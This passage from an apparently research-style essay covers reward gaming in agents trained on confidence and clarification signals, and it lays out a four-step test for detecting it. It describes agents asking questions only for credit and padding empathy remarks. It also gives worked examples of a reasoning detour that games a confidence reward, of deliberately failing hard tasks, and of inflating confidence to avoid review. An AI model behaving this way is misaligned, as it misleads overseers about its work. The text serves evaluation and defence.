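Rewarding only the timing of questions produced many more of them, but the answers that followed were worse than with both rewards. Answer quality fell much further in a model with 3 billion parameters. Without the usefulness reward, it asked questions about as often as with both rewards, but its answer score after asking fell to nearly zero. This is the clearest case of questions earning reward without helping, although each result comes from a single training run.

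In some of the failed questions, the model only restated the request or answered its own question without waiting for the user. A log that counts questions would include both kinds.

Even the full method asked for clarification too often. Only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its clarifying questions were about clear requests. But on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification less than 10% of the time.

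Whatever judges the usefulness of the model's questions also has to stay separate from the model being trained. When Li and colleagues let the model score its own questions during training, the score for its answers after asking questions fell from 0.768 to 0.359.

*InfoPO* (2026) rewards an agent when a reply changes its next action. This worked well when the reward had a moderate weight, but performance fell significantly at a much larger weight, apparently because the agent sought replies at the expense of the task. A reply can also lead an agent from a right plan to a wrong one, so a changed action isn't necessarily an improvement.

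*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests models on ambiguous references in dialogue. Asking questions did not help one policy, which was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a policy that never asked.

People can sometimes catch such behaviour by reading the runs that score best. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a medical agent that questions patients. During training, its developers reviewed about 50 high-reward conversations a day. Early on, they found the agent repeating sympathetic remarks to raise its empathy score while providing little information.

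### Gradual confidence, longer traces and hedging

Progressive confidence shaping rewards a model when its forced answers become correct gradually, so the model might learn to reason better or might learn only to produce that gradual rise. The best evidence for better reasoning comes from measures that Gai and colleagues left out of the reward. On science questions, the share of the smallest model's traces in which a separate monitor found a flaw fell from 71.0% to 59.0%. Among traces with correct answers, it fell from 58.3% to 43.4%. Accuracy also rose.

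If the model had learned only to delay its answer, neither measure would be likely to improve. The model also became slightly more open about misleading hints, which again suggests that it learned more than to delay its answer.

A model could game the reward by starting its reasoning with a detour that adds nothing to the work. Suppose the model can answer a question correctly before it starts reasoning. If its forced answer is right at all six checkpoints, its weighted score is 0. If the detour makes the forced answers at 20% and 40% wrong, its score is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.4, which earns a larger reward.

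Gai and colleagues don't report whether their models learned such detours, or whether early commitment still predicted flaws after the training. The training may have removed the bad reasoning or only its link to early commitment. A recipient therefore shouldn't assume that the timing signal works as well in a model trained this way as in one that wasn't.

The length of a trace is easier to change than the reasoning in it. After one Countdown model had stopped writing out its reasoning, Gai and colleagues told it to explain its thinking. Only 45% of the resulting traces showed gradually rising confidence, compared with 76% for the model that had kept writing out its reasoning.

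Asking for more discussion of uncertainty has a similarly weak effect. Damani and colleagues told some of their models to analyse their own uncertainty before stating their confidence, then compared the results on HotpotQA:

| Training reward | Uncertainty analysis | Average tokens | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | No | 92 | 0.37 |
| Right answers only | Yes | 224 | 0.34 |
| Right answers and calibration | No | 113 | 0.09 |
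| Right answers and calibration | Yes | 249 | 0.03 |

The analysis more than doubled the length of the ordinary model's output but hardly improved its calibration. The model with the better reward was far better calibrated and used half as many words. So a long discussion of what might be wrong is weak evidence that the agent's confidence is accurate.

None of these experiments rewarded length or hedging directly, so they can't show how quickly either signal would lose its value if a developer did. But a prompt alone can lengthen the output without improving it much, so a reward probably could too.

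### A test for gaming

A developer who trains an agent on one of these signals can test for gaming in four steps:

1. **Keep one signal out of training.** If the reward includes stated confidence, the developer can leave out the agreement between repeated runs, or a separate monitor's judgement of the reasoning. The developer also shouldn't choose between versions on the basis of that signal, since repeated selection can have much the same effect as training.
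2. **Measure error prediction before and after.** Both versions do the same tasks, and the developer calculates the AUROC of each signal among tasks of similar difficulty. The difficulty estimates should stay the same for both versions, or the comparison will mix changes in the signals with changes in the estimates.
3. **Plant tasks with known answers.** These should look like ordinary work and include easy tasks, hard tasks the old version sometimes completed, and pairs of complete and incomplete requests.
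4. **Compare signals that take different kinds of gaming.** An agent can change its stated confidence by writing another number. To make its runs agree, it has to give the same answer several times. To pass a hidden test, it generally has to do the work.

Overall accuracy isn't enough for the second step, because it can rise even when the agent fails hard tasks on purpose. Suppose a batch contains 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. The old version of the agent gets 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones right, for a total of 70. The new version gets 90% of the easy tasks right and deliberately fails all the hard ones, for a total of 72.

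The planted tasks also help to identify questions the agent asks only for credit. The tester can restart the agent from just after a question, change the user's reply and see whether the output changes to match. If the reply asks for figures from 2018 in the first run and from 2019 in the second, the numbers should differ. An agent that produces the same table both times probably didn't use the reply. Another warning sign is a sharp rise in questions on requests that are already complete.

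The combination of results matters more than any one of them:

| Change after training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence falls, but AUROC and accuracy stay the same | The training corrected the level of confidence but not the ranking |
| AUROC rises, but accuracy on hard tasks falls | The agent may be failing hard tasks on purpose and reporting low confidence |
| The agent asks more questions, but success on incomplete tasks stays the same | The agent may be asking for credit |
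| The rewarded signal looks better, but it predicts errors less well | The agent may have learned to produce the signal without doing better work |
| Accuracy rises, and the signals still predict errors | The work has probably improved |

These explanations aren't certain, because a drop in accuracy on hard tasks could also come from unstable training, as it may have with the safe reward that did badly on DeepMath. Reading some of the failed runs can help identify the cause, since responses such as "Unknown" look very different from failed attempts to solve the task.

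The test needs enough tasks at each level of difficulty. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on medium HotpotQA questions fell by 19 points. With 100 planted tasks of that difficulty for each version, a drop that large would be about three times its standard error and therefore hard to attribute to chance. With 25, it would be only one and a half times.

Testing for deliberate misreporting requires another comparison that keeps the task the same and changes only the consequences of the stated confidence. The tester can tell the agent in one run that a human will review any output with low confidence, and in another that its confidence score will have no effect. If the agent consistently states higher confidence when doing so avoids a review, its reports depend on the incentive. That wouldn't prove intent, because the wording alone can shift an answer, so the tester should try several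 versions of each instruction.

A recipient who can't see how a developer trained the agent can still use most of this procedure. They can keep a private set of tasks with checked answers and rerun the agent on them whenever the model changes, without sharing the answers or telling the developer which signals they use. If stated confidence stops predicting errors on that set, they should discard the old thresholds and review the agent's outputs as they would a new agent's.
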